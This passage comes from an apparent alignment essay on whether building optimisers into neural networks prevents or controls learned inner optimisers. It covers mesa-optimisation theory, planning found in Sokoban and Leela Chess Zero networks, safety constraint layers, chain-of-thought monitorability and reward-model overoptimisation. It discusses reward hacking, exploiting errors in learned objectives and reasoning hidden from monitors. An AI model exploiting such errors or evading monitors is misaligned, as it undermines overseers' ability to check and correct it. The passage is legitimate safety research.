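The argument about time depends on the view of AI risk behind it. Scher and his co-authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they defend it because they think alignment is far from solved and failure could mean extinction. Someone who agrees should be wary of almost any new architecture. Without a treaty, though, a researcher who avoids this work removes only their own contribution. That may matter in a small field, but it won't stop a large laboratory that wants a better planner.

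### What adoption would tell a watcher

Dalrymple thought the field worth an occasional glance partly because the success of built-in optimisers would be evidence that training will produce learned ones.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate roughly how strong this evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that large networks gain enough from optimising at inference for training to produce learned optimisers. If they do, the chance of seeing many successful built-in optimisers is, say, 80%. If they don't, it might still be 50%, because engineers have other reasons to use solvers. Seeing many successful built-in optimisers should then raise the person's initial estimate from 50% to $0.4/(0.4 + 0.25)$, or about 62%. Not seeing many should lower it to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.25)$, or about 29%.

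The use of built-in optimisers is only weak evidence that networks learn optimisers of their own, because built-in ones would be fairly common either way. Power grid operators use solvers because supply has to match demand and engineers know the equations, and we can infer little from that about a network that writes essays. If Vendrov is right, programmers also like search because it is quick to write, which doesn't help gradient descent. A built-in solver can loop hundreds of times, whereas a learned one might have to fit into a fixed number of layers.

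The absence of built-in optimisers would also be ambiguous. If large networks already learned good optimisers of their own, engineers would gain little by adding another. Dalrymple's list contains a possible example from 2021, when researchers put a convex solver on top of a language model with 110 million weights. By his account, the combination was noticeably better than that model alone, but only marginally better than a model with 340 million weights and no solver. We can't determine from the scores whether the larger model learned to do something like the solver's job or just memorised more.

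So the inference is sound but weak, and it would be stronger if developers adopted built-in optimisers in large general-purpose models. Even then, it would not be enough to decide whether someone who is only watching the research should join it. Widespread adoption would make learned optimisers more likely and a remedy for them more valuable, but it would also confirm that the research makes AI more capable.

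### What waiting is worth

Watching can be the best choice even if the research is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the research has a 60% chance of a gain of 1 and a 40% chance of a loss of 2, on some scale of how much it helps the world. Acting now has an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If watching first reduces the value by 0.1 but reveals which case is true, a watcher can act only in the good case, for an expected value of $0.6 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

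Real evidence would be less reliable. If the watcher reads it correctly with probability $a$ in either case, watching is worth

$$0.6a - 0.8(1 - a) - 0.1 = 1.4a - 0.9.$$

This is 0.22 when $a$ is 80% and falls to zero at about 64%. A watcher who does only slightly better than a coin toss should do nothing and save the 0.1.

Watching also loses its value if the watcher learns the sign too late. If the gain had shrunk from 1 to 0.15 by then, watching would be worth $0.6 \times 0.15 - 0.1 = -0.01$. This could happen if dangerous capability arrived soon, or if developers had already settled on architectures that are hard to change.

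The result also depends on what other people do. If they would cause the loss anyway but would not produce the gain, watching does not prevent the loss, so acting now adds more (0.6) than watching does (0.5). If others would produce both, watching makes no difference and wastes 0.1.

The example also assumes that someone is producing the evidence. If every safety researcher only watches, the only results will come from people who want better products, and they have little reason to test whether a network with a built-in optimiser has also learned one of its own. A few experiments on that question may be a better use of 0.1 than reading other people's papers. Small experiments would also add less capability than a serious attempt to improve the solver.

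People who favour restrictions see a different risk in waiting. Scher and his co-authors object to pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and a pause has to begin before someone trains it. Meanwhile, AI chips spread and become harder to track. Nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known, so delaying restrictions is riskier than delaying research, since researchers can still join a promising field a year late.

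### Signs that should change a watcher's mind

These results should move a watcher towards pursuing the research:

- Networks with a built-in optimiser show less sign of learned search than otherwise similar networks without one, and the difference persists as the networks grow.
- Engineers read a built-in optimiser's learned objective, predict a failure from it, and turn out to be right before anyone has seen the failure.
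- Developers replace an opaque planner with an engineered one and actually use the access to correct its objective.

These should move a watcher towards avoiding it:

- Built-in optimisers make large general-purpose models much better or cheaper to train, but their objectives stay as hard to read as the rest of the network.
- Giving a built-in planner more time to search makes it exploit errors in its learned objective more often, and further training doesn't fix this.
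- Networks with a built-in optimiser learn another one as readily as networks without.

Anyone watching this research should give small experiments less weight, whether the results are good or bad. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work well in small experiments scale poorly. He also cites research finding that the benefits of several of the most important algorithmic innovations depend on the scale of training. A Mesa layer may therefore help a small model but not a large one, or help a large model much more than small experiments suggested.

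## Does a built-in optimiser stop a network from learning its own?

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a network with a good search built in would gain less from learning its own. Their 2019 paper also has a small mathematical model of when training produces a learned optimiser, though they did not use it to check the conjecture. Under that model, a built-in optimiser may make no difference to whether training produces a learned one.

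### What the 2019 model implies

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. One bit halves the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions), so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can apply $P$ bits, where $P$ is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy.

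Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's responses to each situation, but then it has to divide them among all $N$. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits, once, on a learned optimiser that applies $x$ bits of its own to whatever situation comes up. Training picks the $x$ that gives each situation the largest total:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{with } f(x) \le P.$$

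Suppose $P$ is 10,000, $N$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. Without a learned optimiser, each situation gets 100 bits. With one, it gets $100 - x^2/100 + x$, which is largest at $x = 50$. The learned optimiser then takes up 2,500 bits, which reduces tuning from 100 bits per situation to 75, but it adds 50, so the total is 125. With only 10 situations, the best $x$ would be 5. The paper therefore predicts learned optimisers mainly in varied environments.

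Now suppose engineers build in an optimiser that supplies 40 bits in every situation. The total becomes $140 - x^2/100 + x$, and the best $x$ is still 50. The network improves from 125 bits to 165, but training favours a learned optimiser exactly as much as before.

The answer changes if training only has to reach a fixed target, such as 125 bits. The built-in optimiser and ordinary tuning already supply 140, so $x$ can be 0. A weaker built-in optimiser that supplied 10 bits would still cut the $x$ needed from 50 to about 18.

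Diminishing returns can also reduce learned search, but only if learned search has some further drawback. Otherwise a higher total still means a higher score, and the best $x$ doesn't change. Suppose the network's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the total, and each bit of learned search takes away 0.8 points because it uses layers that could do something else. Without the built-in optimiser, the first learned bit adds about 1 point, so the network learns about 7 bits of search. With the 40 built-in bits, the first learned bit adds only $100/140$, or about 0.71 points, which is less than the 0.8 it takes away, so the network learns none.

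Which case applies probably depends on the system. A heating controller only has to be good enough, and a puzzle leaves nothing to improve once it is solved. Unfortunately, the models that people worry about most, large general-purpose ones, look more like the case where $x$ stays at 50, because their developers keep training them for as long as it is worthwhile.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that learning an optimiser is equally hard however varied the environment is. My extension would also have to assume that the 40 built-in bits simply add to the learned ones. If both searches would find the same plans, the learned search is worth much less than this, which favours the conjecture. But if the built-in search looks five moves ahead and the task rewards looking twenty ahead, a learned search could still be worth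 having.

### Does gradient descent favour search at all?

One assumption of the model is that training can find a learned optimiser whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues' main reason for expecting this is compression, since a search routine can take up less space than memorised responses. Training might therefore produce a path-finder that can solve any maze, even if the training data contained only one.

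*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. Vendrov describes deep learning as tuning a computation with fixed resources, for example 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any search has to fit within those limits. If judging a plan took 5 steps, and the choice of each plan depended on the last result, the network could judge only 10 plans, with no steps left for anything else. A collection of good rules of thumb might do better with the same resources.

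The 2019 paper partly supports Vendrov's argument. It suggests that penalising a network's running time would make learned optimisers less likely, and that most models at the time did better when the optimising was left to training. Vendrov accepts that training might well favour search in randomised mazes, which have few regularities that learned habits could rely on. His argument also doesn't cover systems that pursue a target without comparing options, such as thermostats.

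John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that Vendrov was describing brute-force search. Better methods use heuristics that work on many kinds of problem and split a problem into smaller ones that the same procedure can solve. A path-finder planning a drive from London to Edinburgh might choose to go through York, then run itself on the two shorter trips. It then doesn't have to compare thousands of complete routes, and a network could reuse the procedure on many tasks.

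Vendrov accepted that people solve problems this way, but he wouldn't call it very search-like, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities. So the two disagree partly about what "search" means. *Searching for Search*, a later forum post, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is", which makes it harder to look for search inside a network.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, makes a different objection to the argument from compression, which is that a loop is not compact in a transformer. Most optimisers repeat the same step many times. A programmer can write the step once and put it in a loop, but a transformer passes its data through each layer only once, so ten repetitions would need ten copies of the step in different layers. Gradient descent would have to find each copy separately.

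The post's footnotes exempt recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. A language model that reasons in writing also reuses its weights for every token, so the objection applies only to what happens inside the model between one token and the next.

### Transformers that fit a model as they read

von Oswald and colleagues looked for a learned optimiser in small transformers. They trained these to predict the next element of artificial sequences, for instance ones in which each element is an unknown matrix times the previous element. To predict well, the network has to estimate the matrix from the elements so far. Their hypothesis was that it does this by gradient descent on the squared error, carried out in its internal activity while the weights stay fixed.

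They proved that one simplified attention layer can perform exactly one step of gradient descent. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each element is $\Phi$ times the one before. The layer has two examples to learn $\Phi$ from, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Starting from $\Phi = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, one step gives $\Phi = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the layer predicts that the next element is 4, when it should be 8. A deeper network can do better by rescaling its inputs before it takes the step. In this example, the ideal rescaling replaces 0.1 with $1/(1^2 + 2^2) = 0.2$, which gives $\Phi = 2$ and the right prediction. The more layers the network has, the closer it can get to the ideal rescaling.

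The trained networks behaved as the hypothesis predicts on a range of these tasks. For example, the method needs each position to hold the previous element as well as the current one. The researchers tested for this with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

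This meets the 2019 definition about as well as the Mesa layer does, and is good evidence that training can produce an optimiser of some kind. But the choice of tasks made this result more likely, because least squares is the best way to estimate the matrix in the simplest of them. The learned objective, like the Mesa layer's, is only to fit past data, so we can learn little from the result about whether networks learn to pursue goals.

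One of the networks had a built-in optimiser and just two layers, an ordinary attention layer and a Mesa layer, which does the fitting. The first layer still learned to combine neighbouring elements, as in the ordinary network. That is preparation for fitting and not a second optimiser, so it doesn't count against the conjecture. But it hardly supports the conjecture either, because a two-layer network has little room to learn its own optimiser, and the ordinary network had seven attention layers.

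### Learned planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of the game's rules. The network plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

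The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with a longer one. Making the agent wait for five moves at the start gave it 15 more rounds of computation, and its plans became more accurate.

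A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's internal numbers to make it plan the long one. When they changed the plan for the agent's own route, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Changing the plan for a box's route worked in 56–81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in about 28–34% of cases for the agent's route and 4–32% for a box's.

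*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of this kind. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, and it uses them to extend a path square by square. It also backtracks in a way that looks a lot like search. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can take over.

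It is less clear whether these networks fully meet the 2019 definition, because Bush and colleagues don't require a system to have an explicitly represented objective. They count it as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Still, their results are strong evidence that a network without a built-in search can learn to plan, at least in a game that requires planning. They also found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network, so recurrence may help without being essential. The results don't show what would have happened if the network had been given a planner.

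### Leela Chess Zero, the closest test

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, and it too combines a hand-written tree search with a trained network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights.

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a weaker version does not, because these seemed most likely to need look-ahead. Each puzzle has one winning line, in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again (the "third move"). If the network looks ahead, it should represent the third move before it has chosen the first.

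They tested this in three ways:

- They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its internal numbers for one square into a run on the original. Copying the square where the third move lands lowered the network's preference for the right first move by enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would on average have taken it to about 37%.
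- They found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, could take a 50% probability down to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe managed 15%.

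Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that have more than one promising line. Disrupting the squares that matter to one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but the results varied a lot with the type of position.

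In 2022 Vendrov guessed, without much confidence, that AlphaZero's network doesn't search when it runs alone. The results for Leela count somewhat against that guess, and against the idea that a transformer can't learn a procedure with several dependent steps.

Leela is the closest test of the conjecture because the complete program already has an excellent search. Its network learned to look ahead anyway, so a network can still learn something similar to search when the system around it has one built in.

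The conjecture could still be true of other designs, because of how Leela's network is trained. As in AlphaZero, training rewards the network for matching the search's preferences in one pass, without searching, and not for the moves that the whole program plays. (For the version that Jenner and colleagues used, the examples came from an earlier model's searches.) In the terms of the 2019 model, the 40 built-in bits are never part of the total that training maximises. They make the network's target harder, and looking ahead is a good way to reach it. Leela's search may therefore have encouraged the network to learn look-ahead instead of making it unnecessary.

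Leela is poor evidence about networks that receive the result of a built-in search before they answer, as in TreeQN and the solver layers. Training scores their final output, which already includes the optimiser's help, so they have less to gain from repeating the search themselves.

There is also no version of Leela that learned chess without a search but is otherwise the same. Another team has trained a chess network of similar strength that plays without search, but it was trained on evaluations from Stockfish, which is itself a search program. Comparing Leela with the Sokoban networks wouldn't help, since they differ in the game, the architecture and the training method.

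Finding look-ahead in a network also doesn't show how much it controls the network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers prefer the right move but the final output is wrong. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, but the last layers override it, apparently because they favour safe moves and the solution is usually a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

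The mistake doesn't come from the search that supplies the training targets. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the same puzzles, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move on average. They also point out that developers train reasoning models (language models that write out a chain of thought before answering) in a broadly similar way: the model samples many chains of thought, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the comparison holds, a search run around a language model during training could lead the model to do more of the work internally, as may have happened with Leela.

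### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would train networks that differ only in whether they have a built-in optimiser, then look for learned search in each. Sokoban would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how to find plans in a network that has learned the game. Four versions of the same network would separate the main possibilities:

| Network | Built-in planner | What training rewards |
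|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | The network's moves |
| Planner inside | The network sees the planner's suggestion before it moves | Moves made with the planner's help |
| Dummy inside | Same code and computation, but with scrambled scores | Moves made with the dummy's output |
| Planner outside | The planner supplies training targets, as in Leela | How closely the network alone matches the planner |

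If the conjecture is right, the network with the planner inside should show less learned planning than either the plain network or the one with the dummy module. The dummy is a control, since an extra module might change what a network learns just by altering its structure or running time. The network with the planner outside would test whether imitating a search encourages a network to learn look-ahead, as it may have done in Leela.

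Researchers should compare the networks after equal amounts of training, and again when each first solves, say, 90% of levels. The 2019 model gives different predictions for the two comparisons. If learned planning is weaker only at equal scores, the built-in planner has merely postponed it, and further training may bring it back. Varying the planner's strength would also help, since one that searches five moves ahead might stop the network from learning to plan over five moves but not over twenty.

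A probe will find a plan in any layer that receives the planner's suggestion, because the suggestion is itself a plan. Researchers should therefore probe the layers before the planner, then switch the planner off and test whether the network still forms plans and still benefits from extra time to compute. They should also change the plans they find and check that the agent's moves change with them, since Leela shows that a network can compute a good move without playing it.

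People disagree about what counts as search, so the researchers should decide beforehand what evidence of it they will accept. The weakest evidence would be that the network represents future moves. Evidence that it compares alternative plans would be stronger. The strongest would be an internal objective that the researchers can edit to make the network plan competently for a different goal, which would come close to meeting the 2019 definition.

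Failing to find learned planning in the network with a built-in planner would be harder to interpret than finding it, because the network might store its plans in a form the probes can't read. Testing the probes on the plain network would partly check for this, since finding plans there would show that the probes work on a similar network.

The analysis need not take much computing power or time. Cruz ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card in two days. Training the networks would take longer, particularly because the researchers would need several copies of each to rule out chance, and several sizes to see whether any difference persists in larger networks.

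## Are built-in optimisers easier to control?

Even if a built-in optimiser stops a network from learning another, developers still have to control the one they built. Control can mean guaranteeing that a system stays within certain limits, reading its objective, changing that objective, or predicting what the system will do in new situations. Writing the search themselves helps developers most with guarantees and makes some changes easier. It helps less with reading the objective, since the search may still work on numbers they can't interpret. It can even make behaviour harder to predict, because a strong search tends to find options that a learned objective wrongly rates highly.

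### Guaranteeing limits

The best evidence for built-in optimisers comes from robotics, where engineers use solver layers to keep machines away from obstacles. They often write the limit as a *control barrier function*, a formula $b$ that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The network proposes an action, and the solver finds the closest action to it that satisfies

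$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -p\,b,$$

where $p$ is a positive number. The machine may approach the edge, but only more and more slowly.

For a robot driving straight at a wall, $b$ could be its distance from the wall in metres. If $p$ is 1 per second, the robot's speed in metres per second can never exceed $b$. Even if the network outputs a speed of 5 metres per second, the robot moves at 2 when it is 2 metres away and at 0.1 when it is 10 centimetres away, so it never reaches the wall. The limit would hold whether the network was deceptive or badly trained, so engineers can rely on it without working out the network's objective.

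In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built such a layer into a network and let training adjust $p$, so that the machine would be no more cautious than necessary. They tested it in simulations of cars merging from two roads and of robots steering around an obstacle. In one test they trained the network with an obstacle 6 metres in radius, then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. The network with the barrier layer still avoided it, but an ordinary network took the same path as before and hit it. These results come from individual runs and small sets of trained networks, so they don't give a violation rate.

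The guarantee depends on the information given to the solver. Xiao and colleagues assume that engineers know how the machine responds to commands. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier methods also assume full perception of the surroundings. If the robot's sensor places the wall half a metre too far away, the layer will let the robot hit the wall at half a metre per second while the layer's calculated value of $b$ stays positive.

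Timing also matters because a computer solves the problem at intervals, not continuously. If the solver ran only every 1.5 seconds, a robot 2 metres from the wall would set off at 2 metres per second and hit it before the next update. Xiao and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the merging task, where each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. When cars in the training examples drove right at that limit, the gap could dip slightly below it.

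Perception becomes the main difficulty once robots work from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier layer to a model that turns images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the way, the layer raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both.

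Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and draws a shape that fully encloses it. They attribute the remaining collisions mostly to cases where the system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or drew it too small. The layer also ignores the rest of the arm, so an elbow can hit something that the gripper avoids.

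Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles to the same benchmark. They compared a layer that locates the obstacle once, at the start, with one that keeps track of every object. These are the average shares of episodes with a collision over four groups of tasks:

| Obstacles | No layer | Obstacle located once | Objects tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
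| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

For the layer that locates the obstacle only once, the researchers took the obstacle's position from the simulator. Even so, the robot collided in about a fifth of episodes with stationary obstacles, and the layer barely helped when the obstacle moved. Park and colleagues use a relaxed version of the barrier condition, which they describe as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. The later *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraints while the model is still generating its movements, and reduced collisions to about 17% of episodes. These are large improvements, but that collision rate is still too high to call a robot safe.

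Engineers may also have an incomplete model of the machine. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports simulations in which the controller's model lacked part of the dynamics. Some adaptive barrier controllers had negative barrier values at rates between 42% and 94%. A more robust controller had none, though it stayed much further from the limit. Engineers can instead let a network learn the barrier function, but the guarantee then becomes a claim that experiments have to support. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a hardware test in which a learned barrier's value briefly went negative and a physical safety margin prevented a collision.

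Constraint layers can also interfere with the task. In Hu and colleagues' tests with rotation, the layer raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then got in its way, but on the longest tasks success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, where it may behave erratically. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* that correcting a finished controller's actions one at a time can be short-sighted. In their numerical experiments, controllers with a built-in safety layer outperformed those with a separate filter added afterwards. This is a reason to build the solver into the network from the start.

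The results are better where engineers know all the variables. *T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to set the output of power stations in a standard test grid with 118 nodes. Its constraint layer left no violations above the chosen tolerance, the total cost was within 0.0025% of the optimum, and the network was over 25 times faster than a conventional solver. But the problem uses a simplified linear model of the grid, so the chosen outputs can satisfy every constraint in the model and still break a limit in the real grid.

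The type of constraint also matters. In *Pinet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) built a layer that moves a network's output to the nearest point satisfying a set of convex constraints. On test problems with up to 1,000 variables, violations were well below 0.001, their threshold for a good solution. They also planned routes for fleets of vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but left avoiding collisions between vehicles to future work because it isn't a convex constraint. A vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two routes goes straight through it. *HardNet++* (2026) handles more general constraints, but its proof shows only that violations shrink towards zero as the solver keeps running, provided the constraints are smooth enough.

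A solver can also fail outright. *Beyond NaN* (2022) shows that certain inputs can make an optimisation layer return undefined values, and proposes a check that guards against this. In other cases, no action satisfies all the constraints. Park and colleagues' robot then makes an emergency stop, which suits a robot arm but wouldn't suit an aircraft.

These guarantees cover only what engineers can write as a formula about variables the system has. They can write "keep the gripper 5 centimetres from the cup" once the system has a position for each, but not "do not mislead the user", because nobody has a formula for misleading someone. They could train a network to score each answer for how misleading it is, and have a solver keep the score below 0.1. The solver would enforce that limit perfectly, but a misleading answer that the network wrongly scored below 0.1 would still pass. LeCun's guardrails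 against harm to people would have this weakness wherever they relied on a learned measure of harm. So a constraint layer gives developers control over physical limits they can measure, but hardly any over honesty or good intentions.

### Reading the objective

Engineers know every step that a built-in solver takes, but this may tell them little about what the system is trying to do. In BarrierNet's merging task, the layer's objective is

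$$\text{minimise } (u - f(z))^2,$$

where $u$ is the car's acceleration and $f(z)$ is the acceleration that the rest of the network proposes. Anyone can read this objective. It means "do what the network wants, if the constraints allow it". To find out what the network wants, an engineer has to study the part that has no built-in optimiser.

Giving the solver a larger role doesn't necessarily make a network easier to control, because the solver may work on numbers as hard to interpret as MuZero's hidden states or a Mesa layer's keys and values.

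People can sometimes read ordinary networks well, which further reduces the advantage of a built-in optimiser. Park and colleagues wanted to know which object a robot was reaching for, so that the barrier layer would not treat it as an obstacle. They looked at the robot model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of an image or text the network draws on. After only four trial episodes, they picked one head that attended strongly to the right object.

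That head's signal, recorded early in 80 episodes of the longer tasks, also helped to predict whether the robot would succeed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the signal would be stronger in the successful one about 89% of the time. But the signal shows only which object the robot is heading for, not why, and the researchers could check it only because they already knew the right answer.

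A person or another model can also check a language model's written chain of thought for signs of a bad plan. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that this is a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. On hard tasks, a model may need the text as working memory, so at least some of its reasoning has to appear there. They don't claim that the text includes all of the model's reasoning or always represents it accurately.

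They also warn that new architectures could remove the opportunity by letting models reason in internal states without writing anything down. Some built-in optimisers would do this. An energy-based model that takes 100 steps of descent to reach an answer leaves a record of 100 lists of numbers. A tree search over hidden states leaves a tree that people can draw but not understand. A Mesa layer is less clear-cut, because a language model that contains one can still write out its reasoning. But the model may need to write less if it can do more work between one word and the next.

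However, the reasoning in a built-in search can be readable. Engineers could write a tree search in which every branch is a sentence, or generate many written solutions and select one by its score. They could then read all the options the search considered, including the rejected ones, which is more than a single chain of thought provides. The scores would still come from a learned model, so engineers might not know why one solution scored higher than another.

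Written reasoning has also become a less dependable alternative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. That weakens the argument that general-purpose models are worth relying on because people can read their reasoning. But hidden states are no easier to read as a result, and a developer who replaces written reasoning with a search over hidden states would probably lose more than they gained.

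### Changing the objective or the search

Engineers can change the parts they wrote without retraining the network. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the obstacle, they only had to change a radius in the constraint, and the network's behaviour changed with it. To get the same change from the ordinary network, they would have had to retrain it on examples with larger obstacles, then test whether it had learned the intended behaviour.

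Changing a learned objective is harder, even if engineers know exactly where it is. Suppose a planner scores each plan by

$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2,$$

where each feature is 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't, and training has set both weights to 1. Engineers find a bad plan that has both features, so it scores 2, and they train the network to score it 0. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally, to 0. A good plan with only the first feature used to score 1, and now it scores 0 as well. If the engineers include the good plan in the new training data, the weights settle at 1 and −1, and both scores are right. But they have to think of including it, and a real network has millions of weights and far more plans that a correction might affect.

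People can steer learned optimisers to some extent too. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers edited the network's planned route, and the agent usually followed the new one. But each edit changed the plan for only one level and left in place whatever had made the network choose the original plan. Correcting the objective of a built-in planner, by contrast, changes all its later plans.

Built-in optimisers also let engineers set how hard the system searches, even if they don't understand its objective. A programmer could cut AlphaZero's 800 simulations to 50, or switch the search off, by editing one number. A search that a network has learned has no such number. Developers could give the network less time to compute, but that might also weaken everything else it does. Control over search strength may be the most dependable kind that a built-in optimiser offers, and the effects of strong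 search on a learned objective show why developers might want it.

### Predicting what a strong search will find

Simple statistics can make Vendrov's worry about brittle search more exact. Suppose a planner compares options that are all truly worth 0, and its learned score for each has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner chooses the option with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, it overrates its chosen option by about 1.5 when it compares 10 options, 2.5 when it compares 100, and 3.2 when it compares 1,000.

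This alone doesn't make more search harmful, because real options differ in value. If their true values also follow a standard normal distribution, then on average half of the winner's score is true value and half is error. The winner of 100 options scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8, compared with about 1.1 for the winner of 10 options.

Now suppose, as in the earlier example of brittle search, that one option in 1,000 is a disaster with the highest learned score, and that its true value is −5:

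| Options compared | Overrating, if all are worth 0 | True value of the winner, if options differ | The same, with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Increasing the number of options from 10 to 100 still helps a little, so a developer who tested only these two settings would conclude that more search is better. But with 1,000 options, the planner is more likely than not to choose a disastrous one. The danger of stronger search therefore depends largely on whether the objective has rare, large errors, which are the ones ordinary testing is least likely to reveal.

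Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this works in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers using the smaller models. At first the large model's score rose, but with enough selection it fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When they generated $n$ answers and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-n*, the large model's score followed roughly

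$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Comparing 10 answers gives a $d$ of about 1.2, and comparing 1,000 gives only about 2.4, so best-of-n is a fairly mild form of optimisation. The researchers found a similar rise and fall when they trained the language model directly on the smaller models' scores.

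Recent work confirms this pattern. In the experiments of *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), as the number of samples grew, standard best-of-n selection first improved the answers and then made them worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection over-optimises when $n$ is large. It also cites research showing that training with the usual penalty for straying from the original model can still fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are too common. That agrees with the last column of the table.

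A planner with a learned world model can also be wrong about what an action will lead to, so it may choose a plan whose predicted outcome deserves a high score but won't happen. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) measured this by comparing plans' predicted results with their results in a simulator. Planners that used the model's gradients found plans that succeeded in the model but failed in the simulator. A planner that sampled plans and refined the best ones showed almost no such gap.

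The method of search doesn't always matter this much. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted returns with their actual returns. All the planners' predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when they looked 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. A planner that combined slope-following with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did. Much of the error came from how the researchers had trained the estimate of future rewards, which they had expected to be too high.

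*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a better model could remove the problem. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. If the planner can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, then any model whose ranking differs from the true one must reverse at least one pair, unless it rates every policy the same, which makes it useless for planning. The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs are reversed or how much harm the mistakes would do, so a model that is exploitable in this sense could still be safe enough to use.

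These results are evidence against strong search more than against building search into the network, because a learned search of the same strength would exploit the same kinds of error.

### Limiting the search, and what that costs

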